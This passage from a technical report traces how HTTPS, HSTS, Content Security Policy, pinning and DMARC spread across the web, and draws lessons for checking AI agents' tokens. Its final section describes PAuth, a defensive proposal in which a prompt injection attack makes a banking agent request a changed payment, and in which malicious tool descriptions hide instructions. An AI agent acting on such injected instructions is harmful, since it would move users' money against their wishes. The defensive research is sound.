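Sender-constrained tokens protect an agent everywhere only if every service it uses checks them, and few security measures are adopted that widely. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the HTTP protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, has come close. Between 2015 and 2020, it grew from a minority of page loads to nearly all of them, although each website decided separately whether to adopt it.

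### What TLS proves to a browser

HTTPS sends HTTP messages through a TLS connection. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, list three protections that this gives against an attacker on the network. The attacker can't read the messages, can't change them unnoticed, and can't pose as the website. The last of these relies on a certificate, a signed file that links a domain name to a cryptographic key:

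1. The website's operator asks a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, for a certificate for a name such as booking.example.
2. The authority tests whether the operator controls that name, for instance by telling the operator to put a particular file on the site. It then signs the certificate.
3. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
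4. The browser checks the signature, the name and the expiry date. If any of these is wrong, it shows an error instead of the page.

A certificate doesn't show that a site's operator is honest. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt*, a 2016 measurement study, found early signs of criminals getting valid certificates for malware sites and for misspelt versions of well-known names. TLS also doesn't affect what a service does with a request after it arrives. A booking tool can have a valid certificate and never check an agent's token.

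### Why an optional upgrade left users exposed

Browsers and servers began to support a secure version of HTTP before 1996, but each site's operator had to choose to use it. As *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) describes, the operator had to know about HTTPS, decide that visitors would benefit, obtain a certificate, configure the server and renew the certificate before it expired. The operator also had to move any image or script that a page still loaded over HTTP to HTTPS, or browsers might block it.

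Visitors to a site that had done all this could still be at risk. In 2017, when somebody typed "booking.example" into any major browser, the browser tried plain HTTP first. A secure site would redirect it to HTTPS, but an attacker on the same café Wi-Fi could intercept that first request and answer it instead. The attacker could then keep the visitor on HTTP while passing the requests to the real site over HTTPS, so the site would receive what looked like an ordinary secure connection. The visitor would see the right page, but without a padlock.

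This is the fallback problem again, because browsers had to accept plain HTTP while many legitimate sites offered nothing else. A site can partly address the problem with HSTS, a header that tells browsers to use only HTTPS on later visits.

Sites that had not upgraded to HTTPS also exposed users who mostly visited secure sites. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) point out in *HTTPS by default* that an attacker needs only one insecure page load, on any site, to send a browser somewhere harmful. They write that software for such attacks is easy to get and that attackers have used insecure HTTP to compromise people's devices in a targeted attack.

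### The course of adoption

The security researcher Scott Helme has crawled a list of the top million websites for over a decade. His program requests each site over plain HTTP and records whether the site redirects it to HTTPS. Helme (2026) gives these counts:

| Crawl | Sites that redirect to HTTPS |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | 62,043 |
| March 2020 | 528,498 |
| June 2022 | 589,979 |
| June 2026 | 658,038 |

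The last figure is 80.3% of the 819,002 sites that responded. Nearly four-fifths of the whole increase came before March 2020.

Popular sites adopted HTTPS first. Felt and colleagues found that 44 of 100 leading non-Google sites used it by default in February 2017, up from 24 a year earlier. Across a list of about a million sites, the share was only 10%. They predicted that almost all the leading sites would switch within eighteen months, but that smaller ones would need another five years unless a new tool or hosting service brought a breakthrough. Three years later, Helme found that more than half of the sites on his crawler's list redirected to HTTPS, so the smaller sites seem to have switched somewhat faster than predicted.

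HTTPS's share of page loads rose earlier than its share of sites because people spend much of their time on a few large sites. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of recorded internet traffic, found that only about 13% of domains had adopted HTTPS even partly by June 2016. Google and Facebook accounted for around 65% of the HTTPS traffic. According to Thompson and colleagues, HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and has largely levelled off since.

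### Counting sites and counting requests

The Web Almanac's *Security* chapter for 2025 gives higher figures than Helme. In its mobile crawl, 97.3% of home pages and 98.8% of all requests used HTTPS. Helme's test is stricter because it fails sites that offer HTTPS but still serve visitors who arrive over HTTP. The Web Almanac attributes its high figures partly to browsers, which now try HTTPS first and so reach many such sites securely. The two crawls also use different lists of sites.

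The share of requests that use HTTPS is higher than the share of home pages that do, because a single page can load material from dozens of other servers, many of them run by large companies that already use HTTPS. Felt and colleagues found that the Washington Post's home page made 262 requests to 41 sources. In their example of how counting requests can mislead, somebody spends equal time on an HTTP page that makes one request and an HTTPS page that makes nine, so 90% of the requests are secure but only half of the browsing time is.

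Even the share of page loads that use HTTPS depends on browsing habits unrelated to security. Suppose two people search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine HTTP pages. One opens every result in a new tab, so 10% of that person's page loads are secure. The other goes back to the search page between results, which counts as a new load each time, so 50% are secure.

Protection for agents can likewise be measured by service or by call. Suppose an agent makes 990 calls to a calendar that checks tokens and one call to each of ten small tools that don't. Then 99% of its calls are checked, but only one of the 11 services (9%) does any checking. The share of calls is the better guide to accidents, while the share of services matters more against an attacker, who can pick any of the ten tools.

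### Several forces in a few years

Five kinds of pressure on website operators overlapped:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine starts to favour HTTPS sites slightly |
| Late 2014 | Cloudflare, which delivers websites for their operators, offers HTTPS to all customers |
| Late 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens and issues free certificates |
| April 2016 | Chrome stops giving HTTP pages the user's location |
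| Early 2017 | Chrome and Firefox warn about entering passwords and card numbers on HTTP pages |
| October 2017 | Chrome warns when a user types anything into an HTTP page |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels every HTTP page "Not secure" |

Before 2015, getting a certificate was mostly a complex manual process and often expensive, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025). Mirian and colleagues put the fees at up to hundreds of dollars a year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the University of Michigan set up Let's Encrypt to issue free certificates automatically. Its software proves control of the domain and collects the certificate without anyone filling in a form. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that other organisations built this automation into web server software, large hosting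 platforms and delivery networks.

Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, and by September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, according to its tenth-anniversary account (2025). But the 2016 measurement study found that only 54% of domains were using the Let's Encrypt certificates they had obtained. In the 2025 Web Almanac, 52.6% of sites had a certificate from Let's Encrypt.

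There is good evidence that price mattered to small sites. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) found that Let's Encrypt was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year. Mirian and colleagues later compared the 10,000 most popular sites on a list of a million with the rest, which they called the long tail. Let's Encrypt had issued 17% of the certificates for long-tail sites and 4% of those for popular sites. Of the long-tail sites that changed certificate authority, 29% moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% of the popular sites that changed.

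**Hosting defaults.** Many small operators rent space from a hosting company and never configure a server themselves. Mirian and colleagues scanned the million sites in August 2017 and grouped them by host. They then signed up with eight large hosts as ordinary customers to see how each handled HTTPS.

| Host | Long-tail sites with valid HTTPS | Did the host turn it on automatically? |
|---|---|---|
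| Cloudflare | 80.6% | Yes |
| Amazon | 60.0% | No |
| Google | 59.2% | On some services |
| OVH | 49.2% | Yes, for new sites |
| GoDaddy | 23.8% | No, and most plans charged extra |
| Run by the site's owner | 25.4% | Not applicable |

Automatic HTTPS doesn't explain every difference in the table, despite the large gap between Cloudflare and GoDaddy. OVH turned it on for new customers, yet its share was only a little above the long-tail average of 45%. Amazon had a higher share than OVH without turning it on automatically. Perhaps many of OVH's sites predated the default. Cloudflare's customers may also have cared more about security to begin with. Mirian and colleagues calculated that if the twenty largest long-tail hosts had moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption in the long tail would have reached 69%.

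These companies have become more important since then. Helme found Cloudflare in front of 361,366 sites in June 2026, 44% of those that responded. A single change to its defaults can therefore affect more sites than years of persuading individual operators.

In September 2016, just after HTTPS passed half of Chrome's desktop page loads, Google announced that Chrome would gradually begin labeling HTTP pages as insecure (Chromium Blog, 2016). Google cited studies in which users did not take a missing "secure" icon as a warning and stopped noticing warnings that appeared too often. The first labels therefore covered only HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. In April 2017, Google announced that Chrome would also label any HTTP page where users type data, and all HTTP pages in private browsing mode (Chromium Blog, 2017).

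The labels probably worked more because website owners didn't want visitors to see "Not secure" next to their company's name than because users left. Google has since listed the labels' weaknesses. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users may overlook a label, and that it appears only after the browser has made the insecure connection.

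**Features and search ranking.** Browsers also began to reserve new features for HTTPS pages. Service workers, for example, let a website keep working offline, but an attacker who altered one in transit could do lasting damage, so developers had to adopt HTTPS to use them. Google also counted HTTPS in a site's favor when ranking search results, though it called this "a very lightweight signal", and Felt and colleagues say only that it encourages adoption in theory.

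### How far anyone has separated the causes

Felt and colleagues credit the growth among leading sites to public demand and features reserved for HTTPS, and the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms that added HTTPS. Both are plausible interpretations of a rising trend, but the study didn't test them against alternatives. Most of the changes came within four years, and Helme's published totals have a gap between 2015 and 2020, when nearly all of those changes happened.

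The comparison of hosts comes closer to isolating a cause because it looks at different sites at the same time. But it is still a correlation, and it can't separate the effect of hosting defaults from that of free certificates, because OVH's automatic HTTPS used Let's Encrypt certificates. The effect of warnings is also hard to isolate. Google could strengthen them only as HTTP pages became rarer, so they were partly a result of the trend they were meant to speed up.

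Mirian and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. A site's age gave little information about whether it used HTTPS, which undercut their hope that the problem would solve itself as new sites replaced old ones. The date of a site's last update gave almost no information, and knowing whether its server software worked with Let's Encrypt's automatic installer didn't help either. An easy tool may achieve little if each operator still has to decide to run it.

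ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, says it can't claim all the credit for the rise in HTTPS use. The measures probably reinforced one another, since free certificates and hosting defaults made HTTPS easier to adopt, while warnings and lost features made it harder to go without. In the adoption-threshold example, both kinds of change lower the point at which adoption sustains itself.

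### The last few per cent

After 2020 these measures brought few further gains. Thompson and colleagues examined the remaining HTTP traffic in 2025 and found that by far the largest part went to private addresses, such as a home router at 192.168.0.1 or a company's internal site. These sites can't easily get a certificate, because thousands of networks use the same address and no single owner can prove control of it. Excluding private sites raised the HTTPS share of page loads from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

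Much of the remaining HTTP traffic to public sites was invisible to users. Many companies kept an old HTTP address that only redirected visitors to an HTTPS site. The redirect happened too quickly for anyone to see a "Not secure" label, so few people complained. Thompson and colleagues write that for many of these companies the switch wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention".

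Google announced in October 2025 that Chrome would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting a year later. Users who had chosen Chrome's stronger protection mode got the change earlier in 2026, and on 21 October 2026 DeBlasio and colleagues announced that it now applied to everyone by default. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google describes Chrome as the first browser to do this. Chrome doesn't ask again about a site unless the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks, and it exempts private addresses. Users can still click through or turn the setting off.

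Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning* tells operators that the warning can appear if any address in the chain of redirects to their site uses HTTP, so a redirect no longer hides an insecure step from users.

Google's early figures suggest that the prompt rarely bothers people. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Before the launch, Google had also contacted the companies with the most HTTP page loads and expected them to switch in time. The figures count warnings, not sites, so they don't yet show how many operators switched because of the prompt. Google could set such a strong default because so little HTTP traffic was left. In 2015, more than half of page loads used HTTP, so the same prompt would have appeared far more often.

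### When browsers refuse

Browsers have gone further with weak forms of HTTPS and stopped accepting them. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1, two versions with known weaknesses. Because all four acted together, operators of old servers could not tell visitors to use another browser. Mozilla turned the old versions off in Firefox in March 2020, then turned them back on because some government sites with pandemic information still needed them. Firefox and Chrome finally dropped them that summer.

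The Web Almanac's account of current versions covers only TLS 1.2, TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a newer protocol that includes TLS. The Almanac collects its data with Chrome, which can't load sites that offer only the old versions, so its account isn't independent proof that those versions have gone. For people who use the main browsers, though, such sites are effectively offline. Few sites still depended on the old versions when the browsers refused them, so the episode doesn't show that refusal can start a transition, only that it can finish one.

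Chrome's rule on certificate logging had a wider effect because it worked through certificate authorities. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and browsers accepted them. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, makes such certificates easier to discover. An authority sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. The browser checks for these receipts when it connects, and domain owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. *Mission Accomplished?* (2017) says the purpose is to make the authorities auditable.

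Chrome requires these receipts for publicly trusted certificates issued after April 2018 and shows an error page if they are missing. An authority that refused to log would have sold certificates that failed in the most popular browser. Website operators usually had to do nothing, because the authority logged the certificate and put the receipts in it. Google thus reached millions of sites by pressuring far fewer companies. However, logging doesn't prevent false certificates, and helps only if somebody watches the logs.

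In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, Google announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting a common type of certificate authority key, P-256, on 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. The announcement is part of a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography, and it came shortly after a US government warning about a threat to digital security systems, as Simons (2026) notes in *Chrome will start showing a full-page warning for some websites in March*. Operators have 102 days to replace their certificates, a deadline that would have been hard to imagine when people renewed them by hand.

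### What agents may lack

Nearly all users reached nearly all websites through a few browsers, so when Google changed Chrome, any site that ignored the change risked losing visitors. But agents reach services through many AI applications, software kits and scripts, and no single company controls them all. An agent that calls an API directly usually doesn't use a browser, so a browser prompt doesn't help, and the agent's developer has to build in any refusal.

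A dominant AI application would still have a harder task than Chrome. A browser checks the website's certificate itself on every connection, so it detects a missing or invalid one immediately. An AI application relies on the service to check an agent's token and usually can't see whether the service did so. To refuse services that skip the check as reliably as Chrome refuses bad certificates, the application would need proof of the check that it could verify itself.

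## Security headers: widely sent, often weakly set

A browser checks certificates itself, so it can refuse a bad one. For many other protections, it depends on instructions from the website. A security header is one such instruction, a line of text that the site's server sends with a page and that users normally don't see. For example, one header restricts the browser to HTTPS, and another limits which scripts a page may run.

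Sites use security headers to state their own limits, which a handful of browsers enforce, whereas an agent's token relies on every service to enforce the issuer's limits. Header enforcement is therefore fairly reliable, and the weak point is the limits sites set. A site that sends no header gets only the browser's standard protection. A weak header may add little to that, although a survey would still count the site as an adopter.

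### HSTS and the unprotected first visit

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) defends against an attack in which somebody on the same network keeps a visitor on plain HTTP. *Bypassing HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* recounts that the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike drew attention to this attack in 2009 under the name "SSL stripping", after SSL, the predecessor of TLS. Even browsers that try HTTPS first are vulnerable, because an attacker can block the HTTPS connection until the browser falls back to HTTP, as van Diepen, Zapletal and Kuipers (2026) explain in *Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced*.

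The HSTS standard, by Hodges, Jackson and Barth (2012), *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, removes the fallback. A site sends a header like this one:

```
Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains; preload
```

1. A user reaches booking.example over HTTPS, and the server sends the header with the page.
2. The browser records that this site requires HTTPS for the next 31,536,000 seconds, or one year. The second setting extends the rule to subdomains such as mail.booking.example.
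3. When the user later types the address or follows an old HTTP link, the browser changes it to HTTPS before sending anything.
4. If the browser can't make an HTTPS connection with a trusted certificate, it doesn't connect. An attacker who blocks HTTPS can then keep the user off the site but can't show a fake one.

The header can't protect a browser's first visit to a site, because an attacker present then can keep the browser on HTTP and stop the header from arriving. SSH has the same weakness at its first connection. The browser becomes vulnerable again if the recorded period runs out or the user clears the browsing history.

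Chrome has a built-in list of sites that require HTTPS from the first visit, and other major browsers base their own lists on it. To join this preload list, a site has to send all three settings in the example, with a period of at least a year. Helme's crawl in June 2026 found HSTS on 252,846 sites, about 31% of those that responded, but most lacked at least one of the settings.

| Setting | Sites | Share of sites with HSTS |
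|---|---|---|
| Period of at least one year | 174,988 | 69.2% |
| Covers subdomains | 125,826 | 49.8% |
| Asks for preloading | 73,792 | 29.2% |
| All three | 53,019 | 21.0% |

The list's registration page, also called *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, additionally requires a valid certificate, a redirect from HTTP, and HTTPS on every subdomain, including internal ones the public can't reach. The share that Chrome would accept may therefore be below 21%.

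Sites among the other 79% that set a one-year period without preload may have made a sensible choice. The registration page now says that preloading "is not recommended", because Chrome and Safari already try HTTPS first and the preload list adds protection only when an attacker interferes. The list's maintainers regularly hear from operators who copied the preload setting from a guide, then found their sites on the list with subdomains that couldn't support HTTPS. Removal takes months to reach users.

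The 31% of sites with a shorter period are more concerning, since a browser may drop the rule between visits. Some of these sites may still be introducing HSTS, as the registration page advises operators to start with five minutes and lengthen the period in stages.

Van Diepen and colleagues take the first-visit attack more seriously. They found only about 165,000 domains on the list that still met its conditions, and most major international banks were missing. They propose HSTS-Enforced, which would make browsers require HTTPS everywhere by default. An operator who needs HTTP would have to opt out through a cryptographically signed DNS record or a list built into the browser. Operators who did nothing would be protected, and a configuration mistake would make a site unreachable instead of unsafe.

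In tests with a modified Chromium, the design blocked all practical stripping attempts. Chrome's new permission prompt takes a similar approach, but users can still click through it. Van Diepen and colleagues object to relying on users to judge such warnings.

### A weak script policy and a strong one

Suppose a guest types a short program into the notes field of a room booking. If the booking tool copies the note into its page without making it harmless, the browser of the next employee who opens the booking will run the program as though the tool's developers had written it. The program can then read that employee's data and change bookings. This attack, cross-site scripting (XSS), resembles prompt injection because in both, software treats a stranger's text as an instruction.

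A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a header that can stop the program from running even if the tool fails to filter the note. How well it works depends on what the policy permits.

| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the header | `script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' cdn.example` | `script-src 'nonce-x7Kq2'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'` |
| The developers' scripts in the page | Run | Run if they carry the nonce |
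| The program in the guest's note | Runs | Doesn't run |
| A script from the attacker's server | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| An unsafe script at cdn.example | Runs | Doesn't run |

The setting `'unsafe-inline'` permits any script written directly into the page, and the browser can't distinguish the guest's script from the developers'. The weak policy does block scripts from the attacker's server, but the attacker can write the script into the page instead.

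The strong policy relies on a nonce, a random value that the server generates for each page load and puts in both the header and the tags of its own scripts. The guest wrote the note before that value existed, so the program in the note can't include it. The other two settings block attacks that use browser plug-ins or change the address from which the page loads its files.

The weak policy also allows every script from cdn.example, a domain run by a company that hosts scripts for many websites. Some of these companies run an older kind of data service that returns its answer inside a call to a function the requester chooses. The service is harmless on its own, but an attacker can use it to run a function of their choice from an address the policy allows.

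For *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found 26,011 different Content Security Policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts. They could automatically bypass 94.72% of the policies, and 99.34% of the hosts got no protection against XSS. The percentage was higher for hosts partly because about a million of them ran one of five e-commerce applications, which used only a few different policies.

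Most of the failures were simple. Among the policies meant to stop XSS, 87.63% had `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce. Weichselbaum and colleagues could still bypass 51% of the 2,437 policies without such obvious faults, mostly because an allowed address hosted an unsafe script or data service.

One exploitable domain can undermine a whole list of allowed addresses. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and 14 of the 15 most commonly listed domains had something an attacker could use. The companies that run those domains may not know which policies list them, so they have little reason to change a service that works. A listed domain can also expire, after which anyone may be able to register it. Roth, Barron and colleagues studied ten thousand popular domains through the Internet Archive and found that some seemingly secure lists were open to this attack.

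Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that site operators can't keep such lists safe in practice and recommended nonces instead. They also proposed a setting, `'strict-dynamic'`, that lets a trusted script load further scripts, so developers don't have to mark each one.

### How many policies allow inline scripts

By June 2026, Helme found a CSP on 170,057 sites, more than twice as many as in 2022. Of these policies, 46.8% contained `'unsafe-inline'`. This share isn't directly comparable with the much higher 2016 figure, because Weichselbaum and colleagues counted every policy they could bypass by any method, while Helme counted one setting across all policies, including those that don't restrict scripts.

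The Web Almanac gives a figure of 92% for the same setting, much higher than Helme's. Its chart describes this as a share of websites with a CSP, but that can't be right, because the figure concerns the `script-src` part of a policy, which controls scripts, and only 15% of policies on mobile sites had that part in the 2024 edition. More than half upgraded a page's HTTP requests to HTTPS, and a similar share limited which sites may embed the page.

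The 92% must therefore be a share of the policies that restrict scripts through `script-src`, or about 14% of all policies (0.92 × 0.15 = 0.138). That is well below Helme's 46.8%, so the different denominators explain why the Almanac's figure is higher but don't fully reconcile the two.

Part of the remaining gap probably arises because Helme counted every policy containing `'unsafe-inline'`, including any that used it only to permit inline styles, which are less dangerous than inline scripts. The samples also differ. Helme crawled a list of popular sites, while the Almanac covers tens of millions of pages, many of them on small sites with a one-line policy.

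Neither percentage is the share of policies that let an attacker's inline script run, because some policies with `'unsafe-inline'` are safe. Modern browsers ignore the setting when the policy also has a nonce or a hash (a fingerprint of a permitted script), and developers may leave it in for older browsers. In Helme's data, 41,936 policies had a nonce, so at least 37,528 of the 79,464 with `'unsafe-inline'` had no nonce.

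A policy with no rules for scripts lets all of them run, and neither count includes such policies. A policy like this may still do its intended job, such as upgrading requests to HTTPS. But customers who know only that a company has a CSP know almost nothing about its protection against XSS.

A fairer comparison with 2016 uses only policies that restrict scripts. In 2016, 87% of these had `'unsafe-inline'`, against 92% in the Web Almanac's 2025 edition, so the setting is about as common as before. Nonces have spread from under 1% of these policies to about 20%. Weichselbaum and colleagues counted each distinct policy once, while the Almanac counts sites, but the increase in nonces is large enough that it is probably a real improvement.

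Helme (2026), in *10 Years of Web Security*, calls keeping `'unsafe-inline'` a rational choice for many operators. To remove it, they have to find every inline script on every page, including those added by advertisers and other outside companies. If they miss one, part of the site stops working. A policy can instead run in report-only mode, where the browser reports violations without blocking anything. Helme's company sells a service that collects these reports, so it benefits from this advice. Still, his explanation agrees with Weichselbaum and colleagues, who also attribute the high figure to the amount of code developers would have to rewrite.

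### One unprotected page

A site can have a strong policy on its home page and none on an old help page. Browsers group all pages with the same protocol, host name and port into one origin, and pages in the same origin can read one another's contents and stored data. An attacker who can inject a script into the help page can therefore usually reach whatever the protected pages hold.

Calzavara, Urban and colleagues, in *Reining in the Web's Inconsistencies with Site Policy*, looked for such gaps by crawling 15,000 popular sites in early 2020 and visiting up to about 300 pages per origin. They called a policy safe if it ruled out the simplest script attacks. Only 433 origins had a safe policy on at least one page. At 200 of these (46%), other pages had an unsafe policy or none.

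On 315 Google Docs spreadsheet pages, the server had marked every script with a nonce but hadn't sent the Content-Security-Policy header, so the browser had no policy to enforce. HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, sent no policy with its articles and e-books. When Calzavara and colleagues reported this, HackerOne replied that the missing header was out of scope and a question of best practice.

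One page can also switch off HSTS for a whole host. At Wired, pages under the "coupons" address sent an HSTS period of zero, which makes a browser delete the rule. The developers were surprised, and Calzavara and colleagues suspected that the coupon pages were a separate application. An attacker on the network can exploit such a page by making the victim's browser load it and then intercepting the next HTTP request.

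Calzavara and colleagues classed 81% of the sites with HSTS as inconsistent, but almost all of these hadn't extended the rule from their main address to every subdomain. Only 415 of the 5,352 sites, about 8%, had a page that switched HSTS off.

Protection can even vary between visits to the same page. In *The Security Lottery*, Roth, Calzavara and colleagues requested pages from 10,000 popular sites while changing the browser, country and language. A significant fraction of the sites sent different protections to different visitors, sometimes because several servers with different settings handled a site's requests. A test from one office therefore can't show what a customer in another country receives. Helme's crawler requests only each site's home page, so his counts can't reveal gaps of either kind.

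### Checks that are present but have no effect

A header protects users only if browsers still support it, its value is valid and strict enough, and it reaches every page that needs it. The number of sites that send a header doesn't show whether it meets these conditions. For example, X-XSS-Protection once controlled a browser filter that looked for injected scripts. Browsers have removed the filter, which could itself introduce vulnerabilities, but 163,114 sites still send the header, slightly more than in 2022.

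Other headers fail because they are set to ineffective values. Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy controls which material from other sites a page may load. According to the Web Almanac, 86.5% of these headers on mobile sites are set to `unsafe-none`, which has the same effect as sending nothing. Another 5.6% have an invalid value, often one that belongs to a header with a similar name. Only about 7% restrict what a page may load.

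Browsers usually ignore an invalid security setting and load the page anyway, so the operator gets no obvious sign of the mistake. The Clear-Site-Data header, which some sites use to delete stored data when a user logs out, requires quotation marks around its value. The three most common values lack them and make up 58% of the total, although only about 2,000 of the mobile hosts that the Almanac crawled use the header.

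An ineffective check can do more harm than no check if people rely on it. The Web Almanac warns that misconfigured protections give developers a "false sense of security". The MCP servers with flawed OAuth logins carried the same risk. An outsider can at least read a site's headers and judge their settings, which isn't possible with a service's token check.

### Defaults that change the figures overnight

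Report-To, the fastest-growing header in Helme's data, gives browsers an address for error reports. It rose from about 12,000 sites in 2020 to 289,021 in 2026. About 97% of those sites (279,362) use the same Cloudflare address. Cloudflare turns on a feature that reports failed connections for the sites behind its network, so the growth reflects one company's decision and is weak evidence of what the sites' operators wanted.

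By contrast, only 8,134 sites, 4.8% of those with a CSP, use that policy's own reporting feature, which an operator has to set up.

Helme concludes that protections improve steadily when infrastructure companies can turn them on for everyone, and stall when each operator has to maintain them. The figures fit this well. A plausible reason is that a connection report is the same for every site and can't break a page, while a strict script policy has to match each site's scripts, which a delivery network such as Cloudflare doesn't choose.

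A company that also builds the pages can do more. The Web Almanac found both HSTS and a CSP on about 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder, compared with 36% (HSTS) and 22% (CSP) of sites in general. But a default can also spread a weak setting. In the 2016 survey, more than 600,000 small shops on the Chinese marketplace Alibaba had the same CSP, and it gave them, like nearly all the hosts surveyed, no protection against XSS.

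### A strict header that locked users out

Some protections fail because they are too strict to allow for human error. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) was a response to false certificates like those issued after the DigiNotar break-in. A browser normally accepts a certificate from any authority it trusts. With HPKP, a site sent fingerprints of the keys it would use, and for a stated period the browser refused any other key, even one with a valid certificate.

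If the site then lost its keys, returning visitors couldn't get in. The site couldn't correct the error by sending a new header, because the browser refused the connection before it could receive one. The lockout lasted until the period ran out in each visitor's browser. Smashing Magazine's *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* recounts how pinning made the magazine unavailable to most of its visitors from 21 to 25 October. Helme wrote in *im giving up on hpkp* that the system required "a perfect deployment".

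Attackers could also abuse the strictness. An intruder who briefly controlled a site could pin keys that only the intruder held, then demand money for them. The Register's *RIP HPKP* (2017) lists abuse by hackers and accidental lockout as the main dangers.

Google had promoted pinning and supported it in Chrome for about two years when Palmer (2017) announced in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* that Chrome would drop it. Chrome removed support for the header in January 2019, and Mozilla announced that November that it intended to do the same. Keeler (2019) explained in *intent to unship* that few sites had adopted pinning, largely because it was "too dangerous to use". In June 2026, 654 sites were still sending the header.

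HSTS can also lock visitors out, for instance if a site's certificate expires. But the operator can get a new certificate from any trusted authority within minutes, whereas nothing can replace a lost pinned key. Palmer planned to remove Chrome's remaining built-in pins once Chrome required logging for all publicly trusted certificates, not just newly issued ones. Logging doesn't prevent false certificates, so it is a weaker protection than a correctly set pin, but a site operator can't accidentally lock users out with it.

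### Email rules that only monitor

Email has a similar gap between publishing a rule and enforcing it. Anyone can put a false sender address on a message, so domain owners can publish DNS records that help the receiving mail service detect forgeries. One record, SPF, lists the servers that may send mail for the domain, and another, DKIM, holds a key for checking signatures on messages. A third, DMARC, states how the domain owner wants receivers to treat messages that fail these tests. Helme found DMARC records for 398,597 sites, just under half of those that responded.

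| DMARC policy | What it asks the receiver to do with a failed message | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, except report it | 204,769 | 51.4% |
| Quarantine | Treat it as suspicious, usually as spam | 100,134 | 25.1% |
| Reject | Refuse it | 93,264 | 23.4% |

If somebody sends a false invoice in Birchwood's name and Birchwood's policy is "none", DMARC gives the receiver no reason to block it, although a spam filter may still catch it. Only about 24% of the sites that responded have a policy under which receivers should act on forgeries.

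Monitoring is a sensible way to start. The reports may show that Birchwood's newsletter comes from an outside company that nobody has authorised, and a policy of "reject" would have blocked the newsletter along with the forgeries. But the owner then has to authorise the missing senders and change the policy. Half of the published records are still set to monitoring, and some may have been for years.

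In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk email senders to publish a DMARC record. Google applied this to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. The messages also had to pass SPF or DKIM for the domain in the sender's address. Both companies could refuse or delay mail that didn't comply, so bulk senders had a strong reason to act.

But the rules accepted a policy of "none". They made bulk senders authenticate their own mail, which is most of the work an owner has to do before rejecting forgeries, but didn't require them to start rejecting. Helme first counted DMARC records in 2026, so we can't tell from his figures how many owners published one because of the rules. Such a mandate would produce many monitor-only records, since a domain owner could comply by publishing one. If Google and Yahoo had insisted on "quarantine" or "reject", they would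 have protected more domains from forgery but lost legitimate mail from owners who hadn't yet found all their senders.

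## New agent credentials, receipts and payment approvals

Google and Yahoo could press bulk senders to publish email rules because those senders need to reach Gmail and Yahoo addresses. Most people who design new protections for AI agents have no such leverage over the services that would have to enforce them. They publish a specification and some software, and each calendar company, bank or shop decides whether to adopt them. The proposals differ considerably in how much a service gains by adopting early.

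### Permission for a single task

In the meeting example, the scope "events.move" lets the agent move any event to any time, although the user asked it to move one meeting to Friday. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, PAuth, to close this gap. The user signs the text of the task, and each server works out from that text which calls the agent should make.

Their main example is a user who wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000.

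1. The user signs the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. The bank never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts a rule from the program for each call the bank might receive. Chase's rule is that the transfer must go to the Citi card account and equal a quarter of the Citi balance, and that the balance must exceed $1,000.
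4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record, called an envelope, that also states which call produced the figure.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, divides 1,200 by four and makes the payment.

If a prompt injection attack makes the agent request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to allow that exact payment. An ordinary OAuth check would let either request through, because the token permits transfers.

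The language model at the bank receives only the signed task and descriptions of the available tools. Sharma and colleagues conclude that prompt injection can't reach the model. But the tool descriptions come from all the connected servers, so a malicious server might still try to hide instructions in them.

### How PAuth performed

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a test of agent security. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing an amount, using an unneeded tool or skipping a condition.

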